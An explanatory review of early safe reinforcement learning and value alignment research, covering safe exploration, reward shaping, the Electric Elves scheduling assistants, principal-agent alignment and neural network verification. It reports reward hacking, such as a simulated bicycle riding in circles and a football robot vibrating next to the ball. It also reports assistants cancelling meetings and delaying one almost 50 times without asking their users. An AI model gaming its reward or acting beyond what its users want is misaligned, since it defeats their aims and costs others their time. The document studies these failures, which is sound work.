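### A way back to safety

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, several of whom worked at Siemens, wanted a learner to explore an industrial plant without damaging it. Their test case in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008) was a simplified gas turbine. They call a step *fatal* if its reward is below a threshold, and the important question is how early the learner has to react to avoid one.

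When a car approaching a wall is too close to stop, it is in a *supercritical* state, in which no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal crash. Slightly earlier it is in a *critical* state, where braking still works but accelerating would make the crash unavoidable. On an open road the car is in a *safe* state, because no single action can make it supercritical. The learner has to avoid supercritical states, even though the crash has not happened yet.

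The reward rises as the turbine burns more fuel, but above half power the fuel makes a humming in the combustion chamber grow from step to step, and severe humming would damage the turbine. At 95% fuel and a humming level of 0.5, the simulation's equations give a reward of 3.61, which is almost the maximum, so a learner that looked only at its current reward would have no warning of the danger. But the controller can cut the fuel by only five percentage points per step. Even if it does so at every step from then on, the humming passes 8 on the seventh step and the reward drops below the fatal threshold of −1.

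Hans and colleagues use two components to prevent accidents. The *backup policy* leads the system from a critical state back to a safe one. The *safety function* predicts the lowest reward that would occur if the learner took a particular action and then handed control to the backup policy. If that reward is below the fatal threshold, the learner must not take the action. If the learner reaches an unfamiliar state where it can't identify a safe action, the backup policy takes over.

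Many plants already have a cautious controller that can serve as the backup policy. If not, the learner can derive one from recorded data by maximizing the lowest single future reward instead of the total reward. This is similar to Heger's criterion, but pessimism is less harmful in a policy that only has to get the plant out of danger.

The learner explores outwards from its starting state. It tries every action that seems safe in the states it has already reached, then moves on to the new states it has discovered. In two experiments, it covered much of the safe range and never took a fatal step.

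One experiment used a simple backup rule that adds fuel at or below 40% and cuts it above that level. In the other, the learner derived its backup policy from 324 recorded steps by a teacher. This policy was less safe than it could have been, so the safety function rejected more actions and the learner explored less. Both experiments still produced data good enough to learn policies with average rewards of 1.132 to 1.166, compared with 1.166 for the optimal policy.

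The weak point is the safety function. The learner builds it from states it has visited and then relies on it in states it hasn't, so a bad extrapolation could cause the damage the function is meant to prevent. Hans and colleagues left open how to estimate the function's errors and how to handle systems with many variables. Their simulated turbine had two variables and no randomness, and they had not yet tried the method on a real plant. García and Fernández considered the exhaustive search computationally intractable when there are many states and actions.

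The definitions are also hard to apply when outcomes are random, because an action counts as fatal if it has any chance of causing a fatal step. Both of the delivery robot's routes can end in a crash, so the robot would have to stay at home. García and Fernández describe a method by Moldovan and Abbeel that allows some risk. The learner visits only states from which it can return to its starting state with at least a probability that the user sets. To calculate its chance of returning, it has to know or learn a model of its surroundings.

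### What the designer has to know

These methods avoid accidents during learning only as far as someone already knows how accidents happen. Geibel and Wysotzki's learner needs the least prior knowledge. It has to recognise an error state once it enters one, but it learns what leads to error states by having accidents.

Perkins and Barto's method needs a Lyapunov function. An earlier report, *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000), states that no general procedure finds one for an arbitrary nonlinear system. The analysis usually requires considerable knowledge, and sometimes the complete equations of motion. The report adds that engineers already had suitable functions for many practical problems.

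Perkins and Barto acknowledged in 2002 that this creates a problem for the method. If engineers know how a system behaves, the learner can practise in a simulator, where accidents don't matter, so the guarantee is most secure for the systems that least need to learn online. It still has some value for those systems, because a policy learned in a simulator may fail in situations that nobody tested. They also conjectured that one function could serve a whole class of systems, such as arms carrying different loads, so that the agent could safely adapt to whichever system it met.

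The method of Hans and colleagues requires a safe starting state and a backup policy that works. If the plant has no such policy, someone has to operate it safely long enough to record the data needed to learn one.

García and Fernández argue that learning safely requires some outside knowledge. A learner that explores at random must visit a bad state before it can label it as bad, and a helicopter crash may destroy the aircraft it needs to keep learning. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition started with neural networks that copied policies known to fly without errors. Starting from a good policy reduces crashes but isn't enough to prevent them, because the learner can improve only by departing from what it was taught.

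Outside knowledge can also be wrong. Perkins and Barto proved their bound for the equations that describe the arm, and a worn bearing or an unexpected load can make the real arm behave differently. Lyapunov methods tolerate some such differences, but an assessor would need evidence about how large they can be.

### Learning the missing knowledge

In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues tried to let the agent learn part of this knowledge safely. They replaced the known equations with a statistical model that predicts how the system will move and how uncertain each prediction is. The agent starts with a controller that works in a small region. It takes measurements only where the model implies, with high confidence, that the Lyapunov function will keep falling. The new data reduce the model's uncertainty, which enlarges the region where the agent can safely operate. In a simulation, the agent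 improved a neural network that balanced a pendulum, without ever letting the pendulum fall.

The designer still has to supply the first controller, a Lyapunov function and a limit on how abruptly the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next. The agent needs that limit because it checks only a grid of states and has to infer what happens in between. If the policy is a neural network, its outputs may change so sharply between neighbouring states that the grid has to be extremely fine. Even with 100 points per variable, the grid has a trillion points for Perkins and Barto's six-variable arm, compared with 10,000 for a pendulum. The guarantee also depends on the model's uncertainty estimates, and if they are too low, the agent could enter a state from which it can't recover.

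*Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, from Delft University of Technology, presents an approach based on interval estimates, which give a range for how the system might respond. The approach needs neither a safety function for the whole state space nor a particular form of equation. If a robot's braking distance is estimated to be between two and three metres, for example, the robot can act as if it were three. This caution doesn't protect the robot if the true distance is four metres.

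*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) combines a backup policy with an estimate of accident risk. A robot first learns the backup policy, which makes evasive movements from any starting position, by trial and error and without a model. When the robot later learns another task, it uses this policy to estimate the risk of a collision before each action. If the risk is too high, the robot takes an action from the backup policy instead.

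The designer no longer has to provide a backup controller, but the robot needs somewhere to practise evasive movements. It will sometimes fail while it is learning, so it can practise safely only where a collision does no harm, such as in a simulator. The estimated risk then depends on how closely the simulated obstacles move like the people and machines the robot will meet at work.

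## What if the agent pursues something other than what its user wants?

A learner can avoid every accident and still do the wrong thing if its reward doesn't match what its user wants. Around 2000, researchers ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle and in an office where software assistants managed real meetings. In the same period, two researchers treated it as a problem of delegation and looked for conditions under which a user could trust such an agent.

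### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a reinforcement learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A learner rewarded only on arrival has to reach the goal by luck before it learns anything about where to go. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *shaping*, a term from behavioural psychology.

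In the first experiments, the agent earned an extra reward for riding a bicycle towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the other half. Some later accounts give a different cause. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024), for example, describe the extra reward as a bonus for balancing.

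Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four positions that leads to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, the agent gains 2 points by moving forward and still loses only 1 by moving back, so each round trip earns it 1 point. It can always raise its total by making one more round trip before finishing, so it never has a reason to finish.

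Klassen's remedy is to assign the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, and to give the agent a bonus equal to the change in value. The agent still earns 2 points for a forward move, but now loses 4 for a backward move. It therefore loses 2 points by moving forward and back, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

### Why the agent can't farm a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general. The designer chooses a *potential*, Φ, which assigns a number to each state. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives its normal reward plus

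γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ again makes later rewards count for less. Extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting, when γ is 1. On a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0.

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the agent gains nothing from a loop of any length.

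If γ is less than 1, a single loop can produce a small gain or loss. But neighbouring terms still cancel, and over n steps the discounted extra rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

As the run goes on, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(first state). If the run ends at a goal, the designer can set the goal's potential to zero and get the same total. The agent can't change where it started, so the extra rewards shift the value of every policy by the same amount and leave the differences between policies unchanged.

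Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some task. A designer who knows the task has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Doubling every reward, for example, preserves them but isn't based on a potential.

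The ideal potential of a state is the total reward that the best policy would still earn from there. A rough estimate also helps, which matters because a designer who knew the exact value would have little need for learning. In one test, an agent moved through a grid, where it lost 1 point for each step and its moves succeeded 80% of the time. From a square eight steps from the goal, it needs roughly 8/0.8 = 10 more steps, so the square's estimated potential is −10.

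The Brown slides also describe a football robot that receives a bonus for getting the ball. It vibrates next to the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. A potential of 1 for having the ball and 0 for not having it would remove the incentive to do this, because losing the ball would subtract as much reward as getting it had added (ignoring discounting).

None of this helps if the original reward is wrong. A lift dispatcher that earns reward only for short waits will still jolt its passengers, and adding a potential will only help it learn to do so sooner. The theorem also covers only the best policy, not what the agent does while it is still learning.

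Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that researchers have concentrated on how unintuitive reward functions are and overlooked a more basic cause of wrong objectives, people's expectations of what the agent will do. The bicycle example fits their argument, because a reward for progress looks reasonable to someone who expects the bicycle to keep going until it arrives.

### Assistants that cancelled meetings

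From June to December 2000, ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants in their daily work, in a project called Electric Elves. Each assistant, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings when the user was running late, volunteered the user as a speaker and ordered lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what happened.

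At first, Friday learned its user's preferences as a *decision tree*, a series of simple tests that ends in a recommended action. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts and asked what the user wanted. It also asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future, and used the answers to learn a second tree that determined when to consult the user.

When the second tree's output was to consult the user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then changed Friday to act on its own if the user didn't answer within five minutes.

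Once the agents were running around the clock, this led to some failures. Tambe's Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples. It also volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

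Friday was applying its rule correctly when it made the fifty delays. Each delay was reasonable by itself, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. The trees also predicted which action the user would choose but did not factor in how much harm a wrong prediction would do. Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might in theory have learned all the special cases, but only from a very large amount of data.

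### Putting a price on mistakes and delays

In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) presented their solution as a response to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. Friday now used a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states and actions, and the probability and reward of each result. This let Friday choose the plan with the highest expected reward even when it was uncertain what its user would do.

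For example, suppose Friday is 90% sure that its user will miss a meeting. Cancelling correctly is worth 5 points and cancelling wrongly costs 100, so cancelling without asking is worth

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 points on average.

If asking loses 1 point and the user always answers, asking first is worth 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 points. Friday should therefore ask even though its guess is probably right.

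Real users don't always answer, so Friday has to plan what to do if there is no reply. It can ask, wait, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, or take the decision back. Scerri and colleagues calculate the value of such a plan by averaging over the possible times of the decision:

value = ∫ P(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt,

where P(t) describes how likely a decision is at time t, Q(t) is its expected quality, and W(t) is what the delay has cost everyone else by then. Postponing the meeting has a cost of its own but reduces W. The table gives their results for a small meeting in which the user has an active part. Higher numbers are better.

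| User's location | Act alone | Ask and keep waiting | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Outside the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |

The huge losses come from an assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially up to a deadline. The failed five-minute rule was also a form of "ask, then act", but Friday now chose when to take over and could postpone the meeting if its own decision was likely to be poor. The designers also increased the penalty for each further delay of a meeting and effectively banned a fourth.

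Scerri and colleagues varied the penalties Friday used in its decisions to see how often it consulted its user. As the penalty for rescheduling rose, Friday at first asked more often and then less. Mistakes hardly mattered when the penalty was small, and when it was very large, Friday could safely decide not to reschedule. Giving more weight to other people's time had a similar effect for a more worrying reason. Friday stopped asking because waiting for an answer was too risky, even though its own decisions were poor. An agent designed this way may consult people least when a decision is most urgent.

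The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months. After the change, they never repeated the four failures, and their remaining mistakes were usually minor, such as consulting the user a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from ten colleagues in one research group, including the agents' designers, and there was no control group.

The users also adapted to the agents. Some started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because Friday posted their location on a web page. The project's 2008 retrospective, *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, lists privacy and social norms among the issues nobody had anticipated. The reward function covered delays, interruptions and attendance but had no term for privacy, so a Friday that maximized it perfectly would still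 have published users' locations.

### Rules that users can add

Users often know things about their own habits that a designer doesn't, so Pynadath and Tambe let them add four types of constraint, which forbid a state, forbid an action in a state, require a state or require an action. Some users kept their lunch hour free by forbidding the Friday agent to move meetings to noon. Others forbade it to act without asking in certain situations.

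To satisfy a forbidding constraint, a policy must have no chance of breaking it. The planner first marks the states the user has forbidden. It then works backwards and rules out every action that might lead to a marked state. If this leaves no permitted action in some state, the planner marks that state too, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

If a meeting is due at 11:45 and the user has forbidden noon, for example, Friday can't postpone it by 15 minutes. If the user has also forbidden every other action at 11:45, Friday must avoid moving a meeting to 11:45.

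Among the remaining actions, the planner prefers those that satisfy more of the user's requirements, and only then compares expected rewards. Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent that starts in an unmarked state and follows the resulting policy will never break a forbidding constraint. They do this by counting the steps between each state and a possible violation, and showing that the marks eventually reach every state from which the policy could lead to one. The extra computing time grows only in proportion to the number of constraints.

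This restores the strict ranking of Weld and Etzioni's First Law, since no reward can justify breaking a rule. It also extends the ranking to actions with uncertain results, which their planner couldn't handle. But the guarantee, like their violation test, covers only the results the designer modeled and the rules the user thought to add. If the model instead gives every result some tiny probability, the planner may rule out almost everything, as with Hans and colleagues' fatal actions.

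### When the user and the agent see different things

Constraints can correct particular decisions, but someone still has to get the reward right. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002) approached this through the *principal-agent problem* from economics. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent with different interests and designs incentives, such as a sales commission, to align their interests. The paper appeared at the 2002 AAAI symposium on safe learning agents, which also included a paper on adjustable autonomy.

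Here the principal is a user and the agent is a machine, which adds a difficulty. An employer and a salesperson both know what a sale is, but a machine can perceive and do only a limited set of things. A passenger holding a goldfish bowl in a self-driving car cares whether the water spills, but the car may perceive only its speed, its lane and the traffic around it.

Shapiro and Shachter looked for conditions under which the passenger could trust the car, and proved that a designer can always create them. In *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (2003), Shapiro and Gervasio describe two kinds of alignment. *Structural alignment* means that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that also affect the agent's reward. *Functional alignment* means that the agent always chooses the action the user prefers. If the designer establishes structural alignment, setting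 the reward correctly produces functional alignment.

The argument is simple for a single decision. Let x stand for the features in the agent's reward, and y for whatever matters to the user. Under structural alignment, anyone who knows x learns nothing more about y from knowing which action the agent took. The designer then sets

R(x) = the user's expected utility, given x.

Suppose a spill costs the passenger 50 points and happens in 40% of sharp manoeuvres but only 2% of gentle ones. The car's reward is then −20 for a sharp manoeuvre and −1 for a gentle one. If some action has a 10% chance of ending in a sharp manoeuvre, the car expects

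0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9.

The passenger's chance of a spill is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058, and 0.058 × (−50) is also −2.9. The two numbers match for every action, so the action that maximizes the car's reward is also best for the passenger.

If the designer counted only braking and acceleration as manoeuvres, a car that kept a steady speed while swerving between lanes would get the better reward and still spill the water. Structural alignment fails because the car can affect the passenger in a way that its reward doesn't measure. The designer can fix this by adding lane changes to x. If the designer can't find a short list of suitable features, x can include everything the agent perceives and does. Structural alignment then holds automatically, so it is always possible.

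The last resort is rarely practical because the user has to assess every combination of features. Ten features with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and thirty such features give more than a billion. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledged that the assessment could become very large without good substitutes for the things the user cares about.

### Four drivers with one set of skills

Shapiro had already tested how far the reward alone could shape behaviour. In a freeway simulation with several hundred cars, the same driving program learned from four different reward functions. One version, the "goldfish driver", lost reward for every change of speed or lane. Of the four, it learned to cut in front of other cars the least, but it also followed the car ahead most closely. Shapiro and Gervasio explain that a driver who avoids changing speed tends to creep up on the car ahead. The reward included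 no penalty for tailgating, though a passenger who wanted a smooth ride would probably object to that too.

The "reckless driver" earned reward for near misses, but it couldn't drive into the car in front because the program's first rule was to brake before an imminent collision. The learned preferences applied only where the program left a choice. Leveson recommends this same separation of mission and constraints. It worked here partly because the simulated emergency brake always slowed the car in time.

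Shapiro and Gervasio call their main result the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can for its user, and the user can know this before the agent starts learning. But a perfectly aligned car could still drive badly if its sensors were poor.

The guarantee also requires the user to assign the right number to each situation. Even correct numbers can become outdated. If the car moves to a road full of potholes, for example, gentle manoeuvres will spill more water than they did during the assessment, and the reward will be wrong.

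Aligning an agent with its user also doesn't protect other people. If a user didn't mind keeping colleagues waiting, a perfectly aligned Friday might still have delayed their meeting fifty times.

### Letting the agent find out

An agent can also learn what its user wants from the user's choices, which spares the user a long assessment. Shapiro and Gervasio planned to combine their agents with programs that already did this. One of these, INCA, helped people schedule responses to hazardous material spills. It proposed several schedules, let the user pick one, and adjusted the weights in its utility function after each choice.

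*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't initially know what that reward is. Friday was uncertain about facts, such as whether its user would arrive on time, but its designers had fixed the penalty for each delay. In the 2016 game, the robot is also uncertain about the reward, so it has a reason to learn about it before acting.

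In ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning*, a robot infers a person's reward from behaviour it assumes is optimal for someone acting alone. The 2016 paper proves that such behaviour isn't optimal when the person is working with a robot that is trying to learn. For example, someone who makes only her favourite coffee shows the robot nothing about what she would like when the coffee runs out. Making tea as well wastes a minute but teaches the robot something useful. The best strategies in the paper's game include this kind of teaching, along with active learning by the robot.

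The paper shows how to turn the search for the best joint strategy into a single-agent planning problem with hidden information, and derives an approximate algorithm. Unlike Shapiro and Shachter's method, this approach doesn't require anyone to write down the user's utility, but the robot still needs a set of possible reward functions and a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. If the set doesn't contain the user's real preferences, watching the user for longer won't correct the error.

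The 1999 theorem also implies a limit on what the robot can learn by watching. Adding a potential to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the robot can't tell from even perfect behaviour whether the person's reward includes one. That ambiguity is harmless, because the same actions are best under both rewards. Other ambiguities may matter when the surroundings change. If someone always takes the long way to work through a park, a robot can't tell whether she likes the park or dislikes the kerbs on the short route, and in another town the best route for her may depend on which is true. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* cites research in which combining observations from several tasks reduced this kind of ambiguity.

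## What evidence would justify a neural network in a safety role?

A neural network that stops a saw when it recognises the carpenter's hand needs good evidence behind it before anyone switches it on, because the carpenter can't correct a failure afterwards as the user of a scheduling assistant can. Its developers might train it and freeze its weights before taking it to an assessor. Zakrzewski discussed such pretrained networks in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent on checking networks for uses such as aircraft fuel gauges. He argued that people thought neural networks unpredictable mainly because they confused training, which can be unpredictable, with the operation of a trained network, which is not.

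The assessor has to find out what a neural network will output for images that nobody has tried. Complete structural coverage of the code, which DO-178B requires, provides almost no evidence about the weights. Researchers tried checking whether each input resembles the training data, proving limits on the output that hold for all inputs, and building a safety case around hazards.

### Is the input familiar?

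Training reduces a network's total error on a set of examples. It corrects a poor fit where there are many similar examples, because their errors add a lot to the total. A poor fit where there are no examples adds nothing, so training does not correct it, and the output there is whatever the weights happen to produce.

Christopher Bishop considered such inputs an important source of errors once a network is in routine use. His 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, gives a way to measure how novel an input is and examines how novelty relates to the reliability of the output. *Novelty detection* means recognising inputs unlike those in a system's training data. The usual approach is to estimate the density of the training inputs, which is high where they crowd together, and to reject any new input where the density is below a threshold. A simple estimate puts a small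 bell curve on each of the n training inputs and averages the curves:

density(x) = (1/n) × [bell(x − x₁) + … + bell(x − xₙ)].

Suppose a gauge read 4.8, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.3 during training, and the density estimate is the average of four normal curves, one centred on each reading, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimated density is about 1.25 at a reading of 5.2 and about 0.001 at 6.0. With a threshold of 0.01, the system would accept 5.2 and reject 6.0.

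Bishop demonstrated his procedure on pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) aims to monitor the flow from outside the pipe, and recommends a statistical approach for problems that are hard to model from first principles, if there are enough labelled data. A novelty check suits this job because the operator gets a warning, instead of a wrong figure presented as reliable, if the water content drifts beyond the range in the training data. Such a drift is an example of what the 2016 agenda calls distributional shift. But an assessor can't tell from a demonstration on one application how often the check would miss an input that the network gets wrong.

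The system also needs a safe response when it rejects an input. A pipeline monitor can prompt a manual measurement, and a saw can stop. But if the saw's camera takes ten images a second and the threshold rejects 1% of ordinary images, the blade will stop about every ten seconds (assuming rejections are independent), and the carpenter will soon disconnect the safety system. A threshold that rejects fewer images stops the saw less often but accepts more images that the network can't handle.

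A network can also be wrong about an input that resembles its training data. A hand in a wood-coloured glove may look much like the training images of bare wood, and the network may then let the blade run. Someone can also cause such failures deliberately by altering an input slightly. These altered inputs are called *adversarial examples*, and they can stay very close to familiar ones. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) cites research which found that existing defences lacked thorough evaluation and often couldn't even detect such inputs.

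### When foreign data look more familiar than the training data

Density estimates can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind trained density models on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave them photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had trained on, so a threshold that accepted the animals and vehicles would have accepted the house numbers too.

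With many inputs, the density can be highest at a reading that practically never occurs. Suppose a detector monitors 1,000 independent sensor channels, each scaled so that its readings follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest when every channel reads exactly 0, but the squares of a real set of readings add up to about 1,000, give or take 45. The natural logarithm of the density falls from its peak by half the sum of the squares, so the density at the all-zero reading is about e⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷, times that of a typical one. If a fault made every channel report its average value, the detector would rate the result as more familiar than anything in the training data.

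An engineer can catch this fault by also rejecting inputs whose density is suspiciously high, but this misses foreign data whose density falls in the normal range. Other detectors draw a boundary around the training data without estimating a density, but they still have to guess, in part, where the boundary should go in regions with no examples.

None of these methods can make up for gaps or mistakes in the data. If the training set includes images of hands with the wrong label, the detector will treat similar images as familiar. Showing that training data are complete and accurate enough is one of the unsolved problems in the 2026 rail draft. A novelty detector depends on a solution because the training data define what it accepts.

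### Bounding the error between test points

Zakrzewski wanted a guarantee that covers every permitted input, including those between test points. Fuel tilts in its tank as an aircraft manoeuvres, so a gauge must calculate the quantity from the position of the fuel's surface. Engineers traditionally stored the answers in a lookup table. A table with 100 values for each of three inputs has a million entries, while a network with three inputs and 20 units in its middle layer has 101 adjustable numbers. The network is an attractive replacement if someone can show that its outputs always stay close to the table's values.

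*Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) gives a method for bounding the difference between a trained network and the function it is meant to reproduce. The engineer first measures the difference on an evenly spaced grid of test points, then uses a limit on the slopes of both functions to bound the difference everywhere else.

Take a single input with grid points 0.01 apart. Suppose the network is within 0.03 of the table at every grid point, and the difference between them can't change by more than 4 units of output per unit of input. No input is more than 0.005 from a grid point, so the error anywhere is at most

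0.03 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.05.

The slope limit comes from the weights. The smooth function inside a neuron is often the logistic curve, whose slope never exceeds 1/4. A neuron with an input weight of 6 and an output weight of 2 can therefore contribute at most 6 × 1/4 × 2 = 3 to the slope of the network's output. If the network had only this neuron, and the table's slope never exceeded 1, the difference between their outputs could change at a rate of at most 4.

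With more neurons, adding up their separate limits often overstates the true slope, because their effects partly cancel. Zakrzewski's patent therefore includes a second bound, based on the difference between the two functions' slopes at the grid points and a limit on how quickly those slopes can change. If the slopes nearly match at the grid points, the error can grow only a little between them, and a coarser grid may be enough.

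Testing a network on a grid covering all its inputs can take too many tests to be practical. With 100 points per input, a network with three inputs needs a million tests, but one with ten inputs needs 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰, which would take about three million years at a million tests a second.

The patent contains a partial way around this. A fuel gauge may receive many overlapping sensor signals, but in a simulation a few variables determine all of these signals, such as two angles, the height of the fuel, its temperature and the aircraft's acceleration. A grid over these five variables needs 10¹⁰ tests, which take just under three hours at the same speed, however many sensors there are. Sensor noise adds a separate term to the error bound.

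*Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (Zakrzewski, 2004) uses statistical sampling to reduce the number of tests. By the 3/p rule, three million random tests without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one input in a million fails. The number of tests needed does not grow with the number of input variables, but sampling cannot guarantee that the network is correct for every input, because the tests can miss a small region where it fails. The claim also applies only if the inputs in service follow the same distribution as the test inputs.

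The grid method gives the strongest result for a network that copies something engineers already trust. Zakrzewski made clear that his bounds are relative to the table or the simulation, so if the simulation misrepresents the tank, the network will be wrong as well. A saw's developers have no such reference, because they wouldn't have needed to train a network if they had a table that correctly classified every image of a hand.

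### Searching with intervals

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) tried to prove a simpler property that needs no reference function, namely that the network's output never leaves a given range. Their method examines whole regions of inputs at once.

The method replaces each neuron's smooth curve with a row of boxes that contain it. The curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a box of width p needs a height of at most p/4. The resulting approximate network takes a range of inputs and returns a range that includes every output the real network could produce from them. If the approximate network's outputs always stay within the permitted range, the real network's outputs do too.

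The blurring also causes false alarms. With p = 0.5, each box is 0.125 high, so three neurons with output weights of 1 can make the output range 0.375 wide even if the real output hardly varies. The procedure therefore runs in a loop:

1. A solver searches for any region of inputs where the blurred network can leave the permitted range. If there is none, the real network is safe.
2. If the solver finds one, the program runs the real network on the midpoint of that region. If the real output is out of range, the network is unsafe, and the program returns the input that proves it.
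3. Otherwise the alarm was false. The program makes the boxes narrower and starts again.

The test case was an industrial robot arm with six joints. A network used the joint angles to predict the position of the arm's tip along one axis. All 141 training examples came from a region within 0.35 metres of the centre, so a prediction outside that region counted as unsafe. The network had three neurons in its middle layer and 25 adjustable numbers in total.

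The network was good by ordinary standards. Pulina and Tacchella trained it 141 times, each time leaving out one example and testing on it. The typical error was 0.024 metres and the largest was 0.123. But the solver found inputs that gave predictions more than 0.55 metres from the centre, and the tightest range it could prove was ±0.575 metres, 64% wider than the intended one. For one set of joint angles the solver found, the network predicted 0.484 metres when the correct answer was 0.17. That error is more than twice as large as any in the tests, which is good evidence that average accuracy on held-out examples can't replace a search.

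The proof for ±0.575 metres took about six seconds. Narrow boxes slow the solver down, however. Checking a looser range took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. The program therefore starts with wide boxes and narrows them only after a false alarm.

### Repairing the network

A false alarm identifies inputs for which the network's output is close to unsafe. Pulina and Tacchella added these inputs to the training data and retrained the network. For comparison, they also trained networks with an extra example chosen at random.

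| Added to the training data | Range the program could prove, in metres |
|---|---|
| Nothing | ±0.575 |
| One random input (ten networks) | ±0.47 to ±0.6 |
| One weak spot | ±0.4 |
| One weak spot, then one random input (ten networks) | ±0.4 to ±0.56 |
| Two weak spots | ±0.355 |

Two well-chosen examples nearly closed the gap. Their correct answers came from a simulator, but networks are most useful where no simulator is available. The researchers therefore also tried an automatic version, which labelled each weak spot with the network's own prediction and achieved ±0.45 metres.

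That figure makes the automatic repair look more reassuring than it is. At the weak spot described above, the network's own prediction was wrong by 0.31 metres, so training on it would have reinforced the mistake. The proven range can shrink while some predictions stay just as wrong. Pulina and Tacchella also report that adding a single example could leave the program unable to confirm a range it had proved before. A proof about one set of weights doesn't carry over to the next, and Gordon's agents faced the same difficulty after each change of plan.

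The blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016) objects that the network was tiny and that the task didn't need learning, because geometry gives the arm's position exactly. It adds that it wasn't obvious how to apply the method to a network that classifies images. Its strongest objection is that a programmer could simply cut off any output beyond the limit.

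This is correct for a range property, which shows how little such a property requires. Capping the prediction of 0.484 at 0.35 brings it within the permitted range but leaves it 0.18 metres from the true value. A network that always outputs zero would also satisfy the requirement. Zakrzewski's bound rules out such a network if there is a trusted table to compare it with.

### How far verification reaches now

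*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* calls Pulina and Tacchella's paper the seminal contribution, followed by many other approaches. Much of the later progress was on networks with a simpler kind of neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Because its graph consists of two straight lines, a solver can treat it exactly, without boxes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used this property to check an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose networks had 300 such neurons each.

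Each neuron can be on either of its two lines, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The solver avoids checking most of them by splitting cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Faster tools, such as Pulina and Tacchella's, approximate the network and sometimes can't decide whether a property holds. Refining the approximation can take longer than checking the original network directly.

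By the early 2020s the best verification tools could handle some image networks with millions of weights. They usually prove *local robustness*, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image whose pixels all differ from a chosen image by less than a small amount. This rules out one type of adversarial example around that image. It doesn't cover an image in which the same object has moved a few centimetres, because the movement changes some pixels by more than that amount. Someone also has to confirm that the answer for the chosen image is correct, because the proof shows only that nearby images get the same answer.

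The collision-avoidance networks were easier to specify because their inputs were physical quantities such as distance and speed. Engineers could write down what the system should do when another aircraft is far away and much slower. For the saw, the property would have to cover every image that contains a hand. Nobody can define that set in terms of pixels, and faster solvers don't help with this.

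### Arguing from hazards

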